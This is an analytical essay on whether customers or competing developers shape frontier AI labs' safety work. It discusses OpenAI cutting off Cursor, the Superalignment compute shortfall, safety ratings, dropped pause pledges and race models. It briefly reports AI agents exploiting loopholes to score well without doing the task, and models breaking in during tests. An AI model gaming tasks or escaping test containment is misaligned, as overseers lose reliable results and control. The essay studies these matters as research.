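### When the developer leaves the customer

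On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. Elon Musk's SpaceX had just completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI set 12 November as the shutoff date and refused to supply any new models in the meantime.

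OpenAI presented its decision on Cursor partly as a safety decision. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), it said that it normally relies on custom contracts to make sure large partners follow its terms and use its models safely. It no longer trusted SpaceX to comply, because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

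OpenAI also had a commercial reason. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and SpaceX makes the rival Grok models. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Programmers can still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own accounts, which suggests that OpenAI objected more to contracting with SpaceX than to the use of its models in Cursor. Only OpenAI has explained its motives, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety contributed to the decision.

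Cursor had little protection against losing OpenAI's models. European rules on switching cloud providers help customers who want to change suppliers, but not those whose supplier cuts them off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Anthropic had similarly cut off the coding company Windsurf in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy it.

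Before OpenAI's announcement, analysts were already advising companies that used Cursor to demand contract clauses covering a change of owner, according to a summary on daily.dev. Those clauses protect a customer's supply of models but do nothing for safety. A customer that fears losing its supplier is also likely to keep two or three others in reserve, so each developer has less of its business to lose if the customer catches it neglecting hidden safety work.

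## What do developers' own records show about what moves their safety effort?

A researcher would need to know how much safety work a developer did before and after a large customer arrived to learn whether the customer changed it. Developers publish hardly any such figures. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that total doesn't show how much went to safety. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models predict text before their final training. This helps outsiders follow how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't measure safety work.

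Economists who model the AI race have to guess what share of their computing power developers spend on safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes 5%.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

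The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The promise also left the timing open. A source told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never learned whether it would get 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little before the fourth year.

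OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024. Half a dozen unnamed people who knew its work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the July 2023 total, and that executives had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. It could have argued that three years remained, or that other teams' work counted too, since it had said it expected many teams to contribute, but no outsider could have checked either claim.

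Competition for chips inside the company is the most likely cause of the shortfall. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned. The team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Customers contributed at least indirectly, because they were paying for the products that competed with the team for chips, but Kahn's article mentions no customer who asked for either more or less alignment research.

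Customers learned of the shortfall only after the team was gone. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it, though Altman said the company had never used that power. In the model of repeated dealing, terms like these lower the chance that a buyer discovers neglect.

Departures are easier to track. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including co-founder John Schulman. A former researcher told Fortune that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Such counts omit new hires and can't show how much computing power the remaining researchers had.

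### What outside scores measure

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including red teaming and protection of model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

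The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret, and some signatories develop few models of their own.

Wang and colleagues ignored press reports and leaks so that they would treat every company alike. OpenAI therefore ranked first at the end of the year in which it disbanded its Superalignment team, and the claims Kahn's sources had made about the team's computing power could not lower its score. A buyer who used the ranking would have learned which companies documented their safety work best.

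The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five companies answered. Anthropic received a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans and research for preventing the most extreme harms. The grades partly reflect openness and public positions, because the indicators include answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. The index's evidence ends on 3 June, before the incidents of that summer.

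A newer set of ratings is based on testing the models directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the start-up Gray Swan measured how often AI agents exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads; attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time. Customers can use these results to choose between models, but they are a poor guide to how hard Google's safety staff work, because two Google models came out at opposite ends of the tracker.

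### Promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company should have before it builds or releases more dangerous models. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

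The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made their promises depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything lasting.

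Pressure from rivals is the most likely cause of Anthropic's change. Anthropic gives a similar reason in its prospectus for not slowing down alone. According to Mowshowitz, it tells investors that the whole industry has to pace AI development together, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can take over the work of improving AI. But a company has reason to blame its competitors even when it is investors or customers who are asking for faster releases.

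Pressure from the Pentagon probably did not cause Anthropic to change its safety policy, although the new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. The Pentagon's demand concerned military use, not the promise to pause, and Anthropic is unlikely to have rewritten its whole policy in response to one meeting.

### Delays and departures in 2026

The US government caused some of the year's delays. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it. The public got the model on 9 July. In June, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Anyone who measures safety effort by counting delayed releases would wrongly credit the developers with both.

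Anthropic's delay in training a new model and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra look more voluntary. Break-ins by both companies' models during tests are the most likely cause, though fear of further government orders may have contributed. Large customers also had reason to want the break-ins to stop, but neither company gave a customer's request as its reason.

OpenAI's customers soon had a replacement. By 19 November, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

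A developer may also delay a release for reasons that have little to do with its own diligence. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), developers may release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or delay to learn from a rival's experience. Early release becomes more likely as the developers' technologies become more alike.

Employees put pressure on developers too. NDTV reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's October dismissals may have weakened that pressure. Neither company has published a count of its safety staff before and after the summer, so it is hard to tell whether any of this changed the amount of safety work.

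### How rivals push developers towards speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how rivals affect safety. In the model, each developer divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the developer down. With more developers in the race, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

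A simpler game, with made-up assumptions, shows why. Suppose all developers have equal budgets, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the share of its budget that the winner spent on safety. If the AI is unsafe, the prize is lost. With n developers, each does best to spend (n − 1) / (2n − 1) of its budget on speed.

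| Developers | Spent on speed | Spent on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 47% | 53% |

The same extra speed raises a developer's chance of winning by a larger proportion when it has nine rivals than when it has one, because its chance starts at 10% rather than 50%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a developer can sometimes gain by committing to a safer pace. Suppose two developers in the simple game compete for a $100 billion prize, and each expects to earn $33.3 billion. If one can prove that it will spend only 28% of its budget on speed, the other's best response is to cut its own spending on speed to 32% of its budget. The first then expects to earn $33.7 billion and the second $36.3 billion.

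The commitment works only if the rival believes it. If the first developer quietly cuts its spending on speed to 28% while the rival stays at 33%, the first developer can expect only $32.9 billion, so its extra safety work costs it money. OpenAI's 20% pledge could hardly have slowed a competitor, since no competitor could check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

In the full model, a catastrophe also harms the developers who lost the race. When there are enough developers, they keep racing even if winning has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway, so they may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita points out in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that common rules could make all developers better off, which gives them a selfish reason to call for regulation.

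*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that developers in this model make their decisions only once, so it cannot show how they would react to each other's progress over time. Gan is also less hopeful about one company setting an example. In his model, when one developer adopts the pace best for all of them, rivals slow only partway, and under some assumptions about the prize they may not reinforce its restraint. Three competing developers get through the most dangerous period of progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

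### Why rivals can be mistaken for buyers

The simple game has no customers, so buyers can't be the reason that safety spending falls from 67% to 60% of each budget when a third developer joins the first two. In a real market, the third developer would also give every bank and ministry another possible supplier. Buyers would gain bargaining power, and prices would probably fall, at the same time as developers cut safety spending. An economist who saw only buyer power and safety spending could easily conclude that hard bargaining had caused the cuts. But in the earlier hold-up example, a modestly better outside option for the buyer left safety spending unchanged.

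The mistake can also make powerful buyers seem good for safety. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and it depended less on its largest customers that year than in 2025. But its rivals were releasing stronger models over the same period, so the dropped promise doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful because it needed those customers less.

Comparing companies doesn't show whether demanding customers make developers careful. Anthropic sells mostly to enterprises and has the best grade in the AI Safety Index, but we would expect the same if its founders had cared more about safety from the beginning and cautious customers preferred to buy from it.

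A strong buyer's effect on safety can also depend on how many developers are competing. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each developer more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but makes it safer when there are few developers and more dangerous when there are many. A strong buyer who bargains prices down leaves developers with fewer resources. If the model is right, hard bargaining could therefore raise the risk in a market with few developers and lower it in a crowded one.

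### Data that would separate the two

The most useful records would be a developer's quarterly figures for safety spending, staff hours and computing power, together with its revenue from each large customer and the dates of its rivals' launches. Researchers could then look for events that changed a developer's buyers but not its rivals.

| Event | If buyers drive safety work | If rivals drive it |
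|---|---|---|
| A rival launches a stronger model | Changes come mainly as customers renegotiate | Developers shift towards speed before contracts change |
| A large customer leaves after a change of owner | Its former developer changes the work that customer valued | Little change |
| Two large customers merge | Their suppliers change their safety work | Little change |

The kind of work developers cut also helps distinguish hold-up from a race for speed. Hold-up should mainly reduce work that a buyer can partly see, whereas a race could also reduce work that no buyer sees.

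A lost contract is useful evidence only if it ended for reasons unrelated to the developer's safety or the quality of its models. OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor comes fairly close to meeting this condition, because a change of owner prompted it. Researchers could compare OpenAI's safety work before and after the shutoff, but they would have to separate any change from the effects of the summer's incidents. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic would be a worse test because the contract brought in little revenue and the government's threats alarmed many other customers at the same time.

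Comparing a developer that lost a customer with one that kept all its customers would help show how much the loss affected safety effort. Suppose the alignment team's share of computing power falls from 6% to 4% at the first developer and from 6% to 5% at the second over the same months. Only about one percentage point of the first developer's cut can then be attributed to the lost customer. Researchers should also check what happened to the chips the customer had been using. If the alignment team got some of them, its computing power could rise because the contract ended, even though the developer had less reason to be careful.

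METR's embedded team at Anthropic might be able to see some of these records, though Anthropic can redact what the team publishes. Records from one company would not be enough to show what moves safety effort, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to compare. Those developers would all have to record safety work in the same way for several years, including quarters in which none of them won or lost a large contract.
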